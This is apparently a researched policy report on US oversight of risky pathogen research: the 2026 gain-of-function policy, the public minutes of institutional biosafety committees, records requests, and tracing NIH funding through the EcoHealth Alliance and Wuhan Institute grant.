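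NIAID had funded some of the group's work, and one of its officials said that the university had not cleared the experiment with the agency. According to the official, the grant applications had not described the experiment, and the progress reports had not made clear that the group's work might enhance a pandemic pathogen. The university replied that it had met all its obligations. It said that its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, that university funds had paid for the experiment, and that the federal money had supported only tools the group used. It also said that the scientists had not made a virus more dangerous, because the chimera was less lethal than the early strain.

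The university and its critics could accept the same data and still disagree about whether the scientists had "enhanced" a virus, because the answer depended on which strain they compared the chimera with. The chimera was much deadlier to mice than omicron, the variant then in circulation, but somewhat less deadly than the early strain, which other variants had replaced well before omicron appeared. The mice are a poor guide to people, since the early strain killed all of them but only a small minority of human patients.

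The July 2026 policy partly settles the argument about money. Its checks extend to privately funded work at institutions with federal life-sciences money, so a university could no longer leave such an experiment unexamined because it had used its own funds. However, the university's yearly report may arrive after the experiment is over. The argument about comparison remains open because the policy lists "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" among its seven outcomes without specifying which earlier version of the agent to compare against. A researcher repeating the Boston experiment could still sign a negative attestation in good faith, and an auditor could disagree.

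In the second case the researchers and the reviewers worked for the same agency. In 2022 a senior virologist at NIAID told *Science* about a plan to move genes from a deadlier type of mpox virus into the milder type that was then spreading worldwide. The aim was to learn which genes made the deadlier type so severe. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the health department what the plan was and who had approved it. In June 2024 the committee's Republican staff reported that the department, NIH and NIAID had misled the committee for well over a year. Documents showed that NIH's biosafety committee had approved the experiment in 2015.

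The department answered that nobody had carried out the experiment. NIH said that its scientists had done only the reverse, moving genes from the milder type into the deadlier one. Even if both replies were true, they did not address the committee's main complaint, which concerned what officials had said about the approval. If the experiment never took place, it endangered nobody. But Congress had asked a simple question about permission, and only an investigation with access to internal papers established that permission had existed for seven years before the plan became news. The committee might never have asked without the scientist's remark to a journalist.

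Under the new policy, scientists in federal laboratories must make the same attestations as everyone else. The mpox plan seems like one the independent body should see, because it would have made the milder virus more harmful if it had worked as the critics feared. But the scientist and a committee at the same institution would again be the first to classify it, and the funding agency that is supposed to catch their mistakes would also be their employer.

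A stronger system would let someone else choose which proposals to examine. The random audit does this to a small extent. Agency staff could also search every proposal, including those with negative attestations, for the organisms and methods most likely to matter, and ask about experiments that the application mentions only vaguely. Publishing the outcomes of reviews would let other scientists notice when similar projects had received different decisions. None of this would have helped much at Boston University unless the grant papers had described the experiment.

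### The dispute over the definition

Supporters of the new definition have a good argument against the old ones. Lists of named pathogens leave gaps, as the select agent list does. The emphasis on very deadly microbes was also flawed, because Covid kills a small proportion of the people it infects yet spread so easily that it caused a global disaster. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that the pandemic had strengthened the case for overseeing a broader set of viruses, as the government's biosecurity advisers were proposing. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of scientific societies, describes the July policy as a move from a limited list to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research.

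In its summary of the policy, the U.S. Government also claims to have replaced several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one, and says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research. Bhattacharya, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), emphasised that the government had never before explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research. He has defended the ban by arguing that some experiments are too risky to pursue at all.

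The claim of clarity is the weakest part of the official case. Lipsitch, who supports tight controls and liked the 2024 version, thinks that implementation of this one could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The text makes both errors plausible. The policy bans experiments that pose a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, but those with the potential for one can go to review. It defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, but does not define substantial risk. It also states that the plan to reduce risks is not a way to allow potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, although elsewhere it permits that research after review. These passages could lead a cautious scientist to abandon a harmless project and a confident one to carry on.

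Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, goes further, believing the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but she has a stronger practical objection, which is that researchers often run an experiment because they cannot predict what it will produce. Another critic, Allen Segal, worries that broad reporting duties and severe penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also reports fears that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

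How much the country would lose depends on what this research is good for, and specialists disagree about that. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* lists predicting how viruses evolve and designing vaccines among the research's purposes. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven said that the riskier kind of gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. They split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One sceptic pointed out that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation identified in a study will ever arise in nature. Seven experts agreed that the research can pose risks to safety and security, and seven, not necessarily the same ones, could identify no outbreak or illness that had definitely come from it. One considered it proved beyond reasonable doubt that such research caused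 the covid pandemic. The eight were chosen for their experience and range of views, not as a survey of the field, but their answers help explain why it is so hard to write a rule that weighs benefits against risks.

The critics' best evidence so far is the list of projects that NIH paused in 2025 under the executive order's similar wording. Many of these projects studied tuberculosis, which causes terrible harm worldwide but spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. These projects may have attracted attention because drug resistance is a natural subject for tuberculosis research, and making an agent resist treatment is one of the listed outcomes. Other paused projects examined the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses directly. Those pauses suggest that officials or institutions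 were unsure what the wording covered and stopped more than they needed to. Some pauses may have had better reasons, which NIH could make public.

The policy's second condition should exempt many of these projects, depending on how the review body interprets it, because a study must be capable of seriously harming society as well as producing one of the seven outcomes. The body could help most by publishing worked examples early. These should include some experiments that plainly do not qualify and some, like the Boston chimera, that would require the body to say which virus the experiment's product should be compared with.

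## Opening protocols and committee decisions to the public

Institutional biosafety committees decide whether most experiments on pathogens can go ahead, without review by a federal panel. Each committee belongs to the institution that wants to do the work, and NIH has tried to offset this conflict of interest by making the committees' minutes public. Its Guidelines have long required institutions to give the minutes to anyone who asks, and since June 2025 institutions have had to post them online. Outsiders can use the minutes to check a committee's work only if the committee wrote down what it decided and why.

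### What a biosafety committee does

The lead scientist writes a protocol, a detailed plan of the experiment with a first assessment of its risks. The committee then judges whether the rooms, equipment, training and plans for spills are good enough. It sets the biosafety level and can approve the work, approve it with conditions, or send it back for more information. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes the experience of Zach Adelman, a geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech. Each protocol was 50 to 100 pages long. If nobody on campus knew the pathogen, he looked for a reviewer at another university. He did not yet have tenure and sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their plans were inadequate.

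A committee needs at least five members who together can assess the work. Under the NIH rule quoted in KUMC's *Committee Membership*, at least two of them must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Many of these outside members are scientists or biosafety professionals. At one point the two at the University of California, Davis, were a biosafety officer from Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. Their expertise can be useful. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark attended, a community member with clinical research experience asked how a laboratory would stop SARS and MERS viruses from mixing. But such members probably share their profession's view of which risks are worth taking, which a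 neighbour might not accept.

Some institutions hire a company to run their review committee. By 2022 three companies together ran more than 1,000 of these committees, mostly for the growing number of clinics and firms that test gene therapies and similar products. One of the three, Advarra, aimed to review a proposal within six working days and kept a network of local people available at short notice. Critics worry that a company known for refusing proposals would lose customers. Advarra replies that its pay does not depend on the decision, and that rubber-stamping proposals would ruin the reputation its business relies on.

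NIH can withdraw money from an institution whose committee does not function. But Jessica Tucker, then a senior official in the NIH office responsible, told Undark that the agency did not audit committees because auditing "isn't really our role as a funder". The minutes are therefore the main evidence of whether a committee works.

### What the minutes should let a reader check

NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* sets out what committees must record, and NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) shows what a full set of minutes might look like. A reader who knows what to look for can learn a good deal from minutes.

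| Entry in the minutes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Members present, their roles, and the quorum | Whether an outside member attended, and whether anyone there knew the pathogen |
| Lead scientist, project, organism and planned changes | Whether the committee reviewed the projects listed in grant databases and described in published papers |
| Risks, biosafety level and extra conditions | Whether the level matches the federal manual and, if not, why |
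| Motions, votes and conflicts of interest | Whether the committee ever refuses or defers anything, and whether members stayed out of decisions on their own projects |
| Training, inspections and incidents | Whether anyone verified the conditions that the committee set |

The attendance list is worth checking because NIH recommends, but does not require, that a quorum include at least one outside member. A committee can therefore hold a valid vote with only the institution's own people in the room.

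Good minutes can be short. In January 2026 the biosafety committee at Michigan State University considered a registration for work on infection with the covid virus. Its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) give the section of the NIH Guidelines that applied, confirm that everyone listed had finished their training, and put the work at "BSL-2+", an informal label for level 2 with extra precautions. A reader would next want to know what those precautions were.

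Even well-kept minutes have limits. They need not attribute remarks to individuals, so a reader may learn that one member voted against a project but not who it was. The protocol usually stays private. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Guidelines for Confidentiality of Records and Access Requests*, for instance, treats every protocol as confidential and only the committee's deliberations as open. The minutes therefore summarise a plan that outsiders cannot read, and they will omit anything the scientist left out of it.

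### The Sunshine Project's survey

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, faxed committees across the United States to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. Reported figures for the number of committees surveyed range from 390 to 439. The fullest independent account of the survey is *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), a report for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*.

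About four in five universities eventually replied, compared with 45 per cent of biotechnology companies. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57 per cent of the private ones produced minutes showing that their committees reviewed protocols. Tulane University, which had one BSL-3 laboratory and was building three more, had no minutes to send because its committee had worked by telephone and email. Rockefeller University said its committee had reviewed 161 protocols in four and a half years, but it supplied the minutes of only one meeting. The Medical College of Wisconsin had reviewed 222 but could produce only approval letters. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory for the Sunshine Project. Washington University in St. Louis offered to let Hammond read its minutes on the premises but would not supply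 copies.

The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, judged by its own standard that fewer than 5 per cent of committees offered adequate public oversight. Others might have used a different standard. Hammond's later recollections also call for some caution. In 2022 Hammond told Undark that Utah State University's committee had not met in about ten years, "or maybe ever", but Field found that the university had supplied minutes from February 2004 and a list of projects approved since 1998. The main findings are more reliable, because several universities confirmed the gaps when Field asked them.

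A committee may have reviewed experiments even when its minutes are missing. Rockefeller and Wisconsin evidently approved hundreds of protocols by some means. But a poll by email may leave no record of any debate, and then an outsider can't tell whether the committee reviewed the protocols carefully or approved them without scrutiny.

NIH responded with advice. While the survey was under way, Patterson (2004) told committees in a memo, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, that "the public" meant everybody, that fees must not deter people from asking, and that requiring travel to read the minutes was generally inappropriate. NIH officials told Field that many universities had simply misunderstood the rules. As of spring 2005, NIH had punished none of them, and in some 30 years it had cut off funding only once, when a professor took a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review.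 It sometimes intervened in other ways. Around 2007, it made Virginia Tech's committee re-review all the relevant research on its campus.

Hammond ran a better test in 2006 and presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007). The Sunshine Project asked every registered committee for three years of minutes and selected 100 institutions with BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. It searched public databases for federal grants to these institutions that seemed to need BSL-3 containment, then checked the minutes for signs that the local committee had reviewed them. It found no such grants at 32 institutions. Among the other 68, the minutes showed review of every such grant at two institutions and of most at 11. At 27, about 40 per cent of the 68, they showed no review of any.

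Some of those gaps may have been innocent. A third of the 100 committees reviewed only work with modified genetic material, which was all the NIH Guidelines required, so a grant to study a natural strain of plague would not have come before them. Matching grants to minutes was also difficult because only 27 per cent of the committees routinely named the organism. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence that the records were useless for checking than that reviews never took place. However, when academic researchers surveyed committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010, the committees' own answers revealed similar weaknesses. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process to make sure relevant experiments reached the committee.

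### Minutes online since June 2025

In March 2025, NIH announced that institutions must post on a public website the approved minutes of every committee meeting held on or after 1 June 2025. The minutes must go up as soon as the committee has approved them and any permitted redactions are made, and stay up for at least five years. Older minutes remain available on request. NIH also began publishing the rosters of all registered committees, with each member's name and role and contact details for the chair and the biosafety officer.

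An institution may redact trade secrets, members' home addresses, and specific details that would directly compromise security, but not information that is already widely available elsewhere. NIH's examples of such information include the names of committee members and lead scientists, grant numbers, and the organisms in use, even if they are select agents.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how well institutions comply, but individual cases suggest that compliance is uneven. At one point the University of Louisiana at Lafayette posted a notice on its minutes page that it had approved no minutes since the rule began, which might mean that the committee had not met or that it had met but not yet approved the minutes. UMBC's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes from Quarterly Meeting* (2025) names the members but redacts the name of a visitor who came to discuss how lead scientists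 keep track of staff training. NIH's rule did not allow this redaction if the visitor was a lead scientist whose project was under review, but readers can't tell whether that was the case.

WCG, a large commercial provider of biosafety committees, had been posting its clients' minutes on its own site. In January 2026, it told clients in *Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (2026) that NIH would not accept this and that each institution had to post the minutes itself. For at least seven months, people who looked for minutes on those institutions' websites may have found none.

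The rule also delays disclosure, because committees normally approve minutes at their next meeting and NIH sets no minimum number of meetings a year. If a committee meets quarterly, the public may first read about an experiment three months after the vote, when the work may well have begun. The minutes therefore let people hold a committee to account afterwards, but rarely let neighbours object in time. To do that, neighbours have to attend the meeting, and NIH encourages but does not require institutions to admit the public.

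Someone could now repeat Hammond's survey without faxing the committees. NIH's rosters list the committees, each institution's website shows whether it has posted its minutes, and the grant databases are still public. The Sunshine Project needed three years of paper records from each committee to make its comparison, which would now be a reasonable project for a journalist or a graduate student.

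### What the August 2026 draft would change

Committees can currently choose whether to use a template for their minutes. NIH's draft policy on research with biohazards (NIH, 2026) would require one, with set entries for the project, its risks, the vote, inspections and incidents. That would make it easier to compare institutions, and harder for a committee to fill its minutes with administrative business, as some did in 2004.

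The draft would also let one member, or a few, approve certain kinds of work on behalf of the whole committee, which the Guidelines now forbid. NIH (2026) lists the eligible kinds, which include work with well-understood cell lines, with toxins that are not on the select agent list, and with unmodified microbes in risk group 2, which cause human disease that is rarely serious. The current Guidelines do not require any review of these unmodified microbes, so the draft would tighten the rules for them. It would loosen the rules for low-risk genetic work, but mostly by permitting what many committees told the surveyors they were already doing.

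The committee would have to record every approval its members gave in this way, but it could attach a list of them to the minutes. Readers would then see that somebody had approved a project, but not necessarily why. The time saved could be worth it if committees spend it on dangerous experiments. The risk is that somebody has to decide a project is low-risk before the full committee has looked at it.

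A smaller change could make committees harder to find. Institutions would keep a current roster on their own websites instead of sending one to NIH each year. Unless NIH found another way to publish a central list, an outsider would have to know that an institution had a committee before looking up its members.

None of this is in force, and no final text had appeared by early December. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes that the policy take effect six months after the final version appears, so the existing rules will apply until at least the middle of 2027.

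### Requesting records that nobody posts

Grant applications, progress reports and letters between a university and its funder do not appear on any committee's web page, and how to get them depends on who holds them.

The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies' records. The requester writes to the agency that holds the record and describes it closely enough for staff to find it, ideally with the institution, grant number, document type and date range. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or longer in unusual circumstances. If it refuses or blacks out too much, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The Act does not cover a university's own files. For a public university, the requester uses the state's open-records law, whose exemptions and deadlines vary by state. Private universities and companies are generally not subject to either law.

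The NIH Guidelines partly fill that gap. They require any institution they cover, public or private, to release its committee's minutes and any document exchanged with a funding agency that the agency would have to release. Virginia Tech says people may request incident reports sent to NIH, emails to NIH on committee business, and public comments on the committee's actions, along with its replies. Requesting the same document from both the university and the agency may reveal more of it, because two offices that redact separately may black out different lines.

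Requests most often fail because of delay. In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting, both of which NIH's rules either required or encouraged. At the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, the committee's public address rejected email from outside. SUNY Downstate never answered. After six weeks of reminders, no institution had sent minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth said after nearly five months that its minutes were ready to post. NYU Langone let a reporter watch an online meeting only from a conference room in Manhattan, with a press officer and someone from the legal department present. It said any member of the public would have had to do the same. Undark knew the rules and kept asking, which a neighbour with one question might not have done.

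Redaction is the next obstacle. The Sunshine Project complained that University of California campuses edited their minutes heavily and inconsistently, and that some minutes referred so often to other documents that a reader could not follow what the committee had done. The final decision on what to release may rest with lawyers rather than biosafety specialists, as it does under Colorado State University's *Policy on redacting IBC meeting minutes and/or protocols before release* (2018). Lawyers have good reason to be careful about trade secrets and privacy, but they also work for the institution that a release could embarrass. Requests also fail when officials have deliberately avoided creating a record.

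For select agents, the bioterrorism law of 2002 also bars the federal departments concerned from releasing certain records under the Freedom of Information Act. These are registration papers that show who holds which agent, details of a laboratory's security, and its notifications of thefts, losses and releases. The public therefore sees national totals for these incidents but seldom learns where they happened. An appeal will not help if the record clearly falls within the exemption.

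The restriction applies to the agencies, not the laboratories. Field noted that the government does not forbid an institution to disclose which select agents it holds. NIH now also bars institutions from blacking out an agent's name in their minutes where that information is widely available elsewhere. A university's website may therefore reveal what CDC would have to withhold. Anyone researching a particular laboratory should start with its minutes, its scientists' published papers and the grant databases, then use the Freedom of Information Act for what is left. *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, is a collection obtained through records requests, and may save a newcomer some waiting.

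### What federal reviewers tell each other

Committees are only the first layer of review, and the public knows less about the layers above them. In its January 2026 audit of the health department, GAO found that agencies had compiled much of what an outsider would want to know but had given it only to other officials. In December 2024, for example, they sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on their dual-use research but gave the public no equivalent. The report covered the risks that reviewers had found and the measures in place or proposed to reduce them.

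FDA officials told GAO that they did not publish the information because nobody required them to. Officials at CDC and at the department's emergency-preparedness office supported releasing more, including how many proposals the agencies had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of risk. The CDC officials added that agencies should consider security and proprietary information when deciding what to publish.

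GAO recommended that the department publish and regularly update the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that all dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended and that it would ensure transparency once a new policy existed. That policy has existed since July 2026, so the department can no longer give its absence as a reason for waiting. In 2023, the department had also neither agreed nor disagreed when GAO recommended that it explain who sat on its review panel and how they applied their criteria. By December 2025, it had not acted on that recommendation either.

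### The argument over secrecy

There are serious reasons to withhold these records. A protocol for altering a pathogen is a set of instructions that could show someone who wants to cause harm what worked and what the researchers expected to go wrong. Other records could tell a thief which building holds which agent. Even facts that look harmless can become useful when combined, such as names from a roster, the organism from a grant and the room from a floor plan. Combining them is much easier when everything stays online for years than it was when each document had to be requested by a separate letter.

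The danger to scientists is more immediate. Virologists have received threats and harassment since the covid pandemic began, and a page that links a named person to a frightening virus could attract more. Companies worry that competitors could read descriptions of unpatented products. Openness might also make the reviews worse. Members who expect hostile readers may say less in meetings or raise their doubts only in private, so the published minutes would reveal little. W. Emmett Barkley, who directed laboratory safety at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of research, raised a related concern with Field in 2005. He feared that turning the guidelines into regulations might discourage scientists from discussing safety openly among themselves.

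Security concerns are mostly an argument for withholding particular details. Hammond, after filing more than 1,000 requests, told Congress that blacking out room numbers and descriptions of security systems was enough to protect a laboratory, and that many records contained neither. A campaigner is not the best judge of what would help a thief, but the government's own practice supports the same conclusion. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes how many restricted experiments it reviewed each year and how many it approved or refused, and the health department's website describes the outcomes of the four projects sent to its special panel. Neither discloses experimental instructions or room numbers. It is hard to see how a thief would benefit from learning that an agency reviewed 250 proposals and rejected three, but Congress could use those figures to check whether the reviewers ever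 refuse anything.

People who live beside a laboratory want to know about that laboratory, which national totals don't cover. The useful record for them is the local committee's minutes, where public access conflicts most with scientists' safety. NIH bans removing names from the minutes on the grounds that the names are public anyway. That is true, but a scientist who has received a credible threat might reasonably ask for more protection. The Medical College of Georgia once identified its researchers by number in its minutes. NIH could allow this for individuals under threat, with very little loss to the public, provided that the minutes still showed the organism, the risks and the vote.

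### Local control in Cambridge and Boston

Two cities in Massachusetts have gone beyond publishing records and given local officials a part in the decision. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for genetics and virus research, the Cambridge city council held a crowded hearing. Councillor David Clem objected that NIH would promote and fund the research while also policing it. The city passed its own rules, which made NIH's standards compulsory, but few other places did the same.

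Boston's rules came out of a long dispute over a BSL-4 laboratory at Boston University. All BSL-3 and BSL-4 research in the city needs approval from an independent committee convened by the Boston Public Health Commission. The city council has 30 days to review proposals for the highest-risk work and raise concerns, but it had not used this power by 2022. In both cities, anyone who works with recombinant DNA must have a biosafety committee, even without NIH money, so the requirement covers privately funded start-ups that the NIH Guidelines do not.

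Whether this makes anyone safer is disputed. Kate Mellouk, who ran research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the local rules did not necessarily add any protection and that the delays sometimes frustrated scientists. Leon Bethune of the health commission answered that the city's frequent involvement, including its inspections, gave an assurance that federal oversight alone could not. Neither gave figures. The benefit to public trust is more plausible. Sam Lipson, who chaired Cambridge's committee, once met two people who had put flyers on cars near MIT that wrongly warned of bioweapons research. He explained the city's rules and invited them to join a biosafety committee. They declined, and he never heard from them again.

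Few towns could do what Cambridge and Boston do, because those cities have public-health staff who understand laboratories and residents qualified to sit on committees. Cambridge also offers these residents free training. In Reedley, the laboratory was discovered by a code enforcement officer who noticed a garden hose.

Local approval also does not replace a federal check. The city approved Boston University's covid chimera experiment, but that did not settle whether the federal funder should have seen it first. The university had told Undark that it posted all its committee's minutes, yet the national argument began only when the scientists put their results online.

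## Tracing research money to the laboratories that spend it

Committee minutes describe one institution's work but seldom show who is paying for it, or whether the institution has passed part of the grant to another laboratory, perhaps abroad. Outsiders can often use funding records to trace money from a federal agency to a particular laboratory. This method fails when a recipient doesn't file a record and the agency doesn't notice, as happened with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit organisation that paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study bat coronaviruses.

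### What each record discloses

The grant application has the most detail about the plan, including the experiments, partners and budget. NIH doesn't publish it, but anyone can request a funded application under the Freedom of Information Act. If a significant part of the project will take place abroad, NIH calls that part a "foreign component", even if no grant money goes there. NIH clears these awards with the State Department before making them.

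The public can look up NIH-funded projects in the agency's online database, RePORTER, which lists each project's title, abstract, lead scientist, institution and funding amounts. USAspending, a government-wide database, covers other agencies too. An abstract can be enough to identify a risky field. According to the federal health department's *Action Referral Memorandum* on EcoHealth, the abstracts of the organisation's three remaining NIH grants showed that each concerned emerging diseases, highly transmissible pathogens or new viruses. But abstracts rarely specify which partner will do which experiment.

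The award notice sets out the grant's conditions and can name partner institutions. Each year the recipient files a progress report, which may include unpublished results. NIH monitors its grants mainly by reading these reports and writing to recipients, so a missing report can leave it knowing very little about a year's work. Outsiders usually have to request both documents.

A 2006 transparency law requires most recipients of research money to report the larger subawards they make to other organizations on a public website. The threshold was $25,000 in the period covered by the main audit of this case, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The reports identify the subrecipient and the amount but contain little about what happened in its laboratory.

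Audited accounts are a second way to find subawards, because they should state how much money from each federal programme the recipient passed on. Organisations that spend a lot of federal money undergo a yearly "single audit" of all of it. NIH is supposed to follow up within six months on the problems these audits find, but it has failed to do so in the past, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants*.

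Auditors are better at finding improper spending than dangerous experiments. The inspector general's staff reviewed 150 EcoHealth transactions and found $89,171 in costs that the grants should not have paid. These included a $5 alcoholic drink and $2,052 for laboratory studies that the Wuhan institute had billed twice. The auditors did not assess the results of any experiment, a task they considered beyond their expertise.

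### Where the trail ends

Public reporting stops at the first subaward. If a university pays an institute and the institute pays a laboratory, the university reports only its payment to the institute. The laboratory may be named in a progress report or in a scientific paper's acknowledgements, but the transparency law does not require anyone to report it. NIH's oversight is similarly limited because the agency has no direct relationship with subrecipients and expects the main recipient to supervise them.

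NIH has also lost track of foreign institutions that it funds directly. It awarded about $257 million to 224 of them in fiscal year 2022. The HHS Office of Inspector General audited these grants and put its main finding in the title of its report, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients*. The 109 reports were due from recipients that got most of their HHS money from NIH (The Washington Times, 2023). A missing report leaves NIH without an independent check on the money, though it isn't evidence that anyone misspent it.

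Private money is harder to follow. American private foundations list their grants in tax filings, but companies generally do not have to publish what they spend on a particular laboratory. Under the July 2026 policy, key staff on a federal grant must disclose to the government their research support from all non-federal sources, but the policy does not require anyone to publish those disclosures.

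Even the government seems to lack a full list of the foreign laboratories it supports. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced evidence of 120 such laboratories, 40 of them in Ukraine. They were in more than 30 countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard says US funds 120 biomedical labs in over 30 countries* (2026). Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, criticised the announcement for echoing Russian disinformation. Neither American funding nor the number of laboratories receiving it is evidence that any of them is secret or dangerous. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, Gabbard promised that her office would keep working to identify where the laboratories were and what pathogens they held, although agencies with complete records of their own spending could have told her the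 locations.

### The Wuhan grant, 2014 to 2022

In May 2014 NIAID, NIH's infectious-disease institute, awarded EcoHealth a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. The award notice named the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a partner. EcoHealth passed $598,611 to the Wuhan Institute and another $201,221 to Wuhan University's School of Public Health.

Two years later, during the federal pause on funding certain gain-of-function research, NIAID read EcoHealth's latest progress report and asked whether the pause applied to its work. EcoHealth planned to make chimeras of coronaviruses related to MERS. It replied that these were very unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop if any of them grew much better than expected. NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition. If a chimera grew more than ten times (one log) better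 than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

NIAID then left the condition out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. It restored a version in June 2018, for the grant's fifth year. This version required EcoHealth to notify NIAID "immediately" if a virus grew more than ten times better than wild strains, and further research on that virus might need review by the health department.

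The grant's fifth year ended on 31 May 2019, and the progress report was due at the end of September. EcoHealth opened a draft in NIH's online system on 24 July, the day NIH renewed the grant for another five years. EcoHealth submitted the report on 3 August 2021, nearly two years late.

By then the covid pandemic had changed how governments and the public saw the grant. In April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute while it reviewed allegations that the virus had come from there. Five days later NIH terminated the whole grant. In July it reinstated the grant, immediately suspended it, and asked EcoHealth to arrange for an outside team to inspect the institute's premises and records.

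When NIH finally received the year-five report, its reviewers found an experiment in which a chimera seemed to have exceeded the tenfold limit. They had no record that EcoHealth had notified NIAID. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president and the grant's lead scientist, replied in October 2021 that the year-four report, filed in 2018, had already described the same experiment. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and thought the experiments were more likely different.

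The laboratory's notebooks could have settled the question. On 5 November 2021, NIH requested the original entries and electronic files behind both results. EcoHealth had no copies. It forwarded the letter to the Wuhan institute and received no reply. NIH asked again in January 2022, received nothing, and terminated the institute's subaward that August.

NIH objected that the subaward agreement lacked the required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that EcoHealth's agreements did allow it to examine and audit them. Either way, EcoHealth had little leverage, because NIH had told it to stop paying the institute 18 months before NIH asked for the notebooks.

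### The dispute over the lockout

EcoHealth says it wrote the year-five report and uploaded it in July 2019, before the deadline, but NIH's system then rejected the submission because the agency had just renewed the grant. It says its staff asked NIH what to do, but nobody answered their questions or returned their calls. Because NIH had renewed the grant and did not ask for the report, they assumed they had complied. Daszak later testified that he wished he had emailed the report.

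NIH concluded from the system's logs that the user had never been locked out. EcoHealth had entered the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021 without sending the draft to the official who had to sign it. The logs do record a locked password on 27 July 2021, after a failed attempt to change it. But the report was already very late by then, and Daszak continued to access the system another way.

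Logs of account access might miss a fault that affected only this report, but Daszak's own explanation is harder to reconcile with a lockout. He wrote in an October 2021 email that EcoHealth had the report ready, but "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to" file it. That seems more likely, and it would have been an understandable mistake. However, Lauer (2021), NIH's head of external research, pointed out in a letter to EcoHealth that the agency's rules require an organisation to file an interim report while NIH considers a renewal. If NIH grants the renewal, that report counts as the one for the final year.

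Democratic staff on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic also found that the available evidence was inconsistent with EcoHealth's account. Their finding is somewhat more credible because they criticised the wider investigation as partisan.

### EcoHealth's defence of the experiment

Besides disputing the date, EcoHealth argued in its reply to the audit that NIH had misread the experiment. Virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus, but this test counted copies of the viral genome, which can also come from dead or incomplete viruses. EcoHealth added that the chimeras' counts were higher only early in the experiment, with no significant difference by the end, and that the test used few mice and had not been repeated.

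These are reasonable scientific objections, and the grant condition did not specify how to measure growth. But the condition existed so that NIAID could decide whether an unexpected result was a safety concern, so a recipient who was unsure what a result meant had good reason to report it.

EcoHealth also insisted that it had reported the result in time. It emailed its year-four report to NIH in April 2018 and discussed the work with the agency in July. NIH raised no concern about the experiment until well after it had terminated the grant. EcoHealth added that the amended award notice did not contain the phrase "immediately notify" and that NIH had never set a time limit. The point about wording fits the 2016 version of the condition, but the 2018 notice required EcoHealth to notify officials immediately.

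The date of the experiment therefore affects Daszak's credibility and may also determine whether the condition applied. If the experiment took place in year four, as he maintained, it fell under the notice from which NIAID had accidentally dropped the condition. HHS holds that the condition applied throughout.

EcoHealth said extraordinary circumstances had kept it from obtaining the notebooks. NIH had cut off the institute's money and terminated the grant, and tension between the American and Chinese governments had effectively ended communication between the scientists. But House investigators found that Daszak had passed on NIH's letter without explicitly asking the institute for the notebooks. A direct request might well have failed too, but it would have taken little effort.

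### What the audit found at NIH

Much of the inspector general's 2023 audit concerns NIH, though it is often cited against EcoHealth. Department policy required staff to follow up on a late progress report within 30 days, but NIH took nearly two years. EcoHealth had failed for more than five years to report its subawards on the public website, and NIH apparently did not notice until July 2020. EcoHealth's audited accounts also understated the subawards in four consecutive years. EcoHealth blamed its accountants' advice, but the inspector general's auditors thought NIH should have caught the omission.

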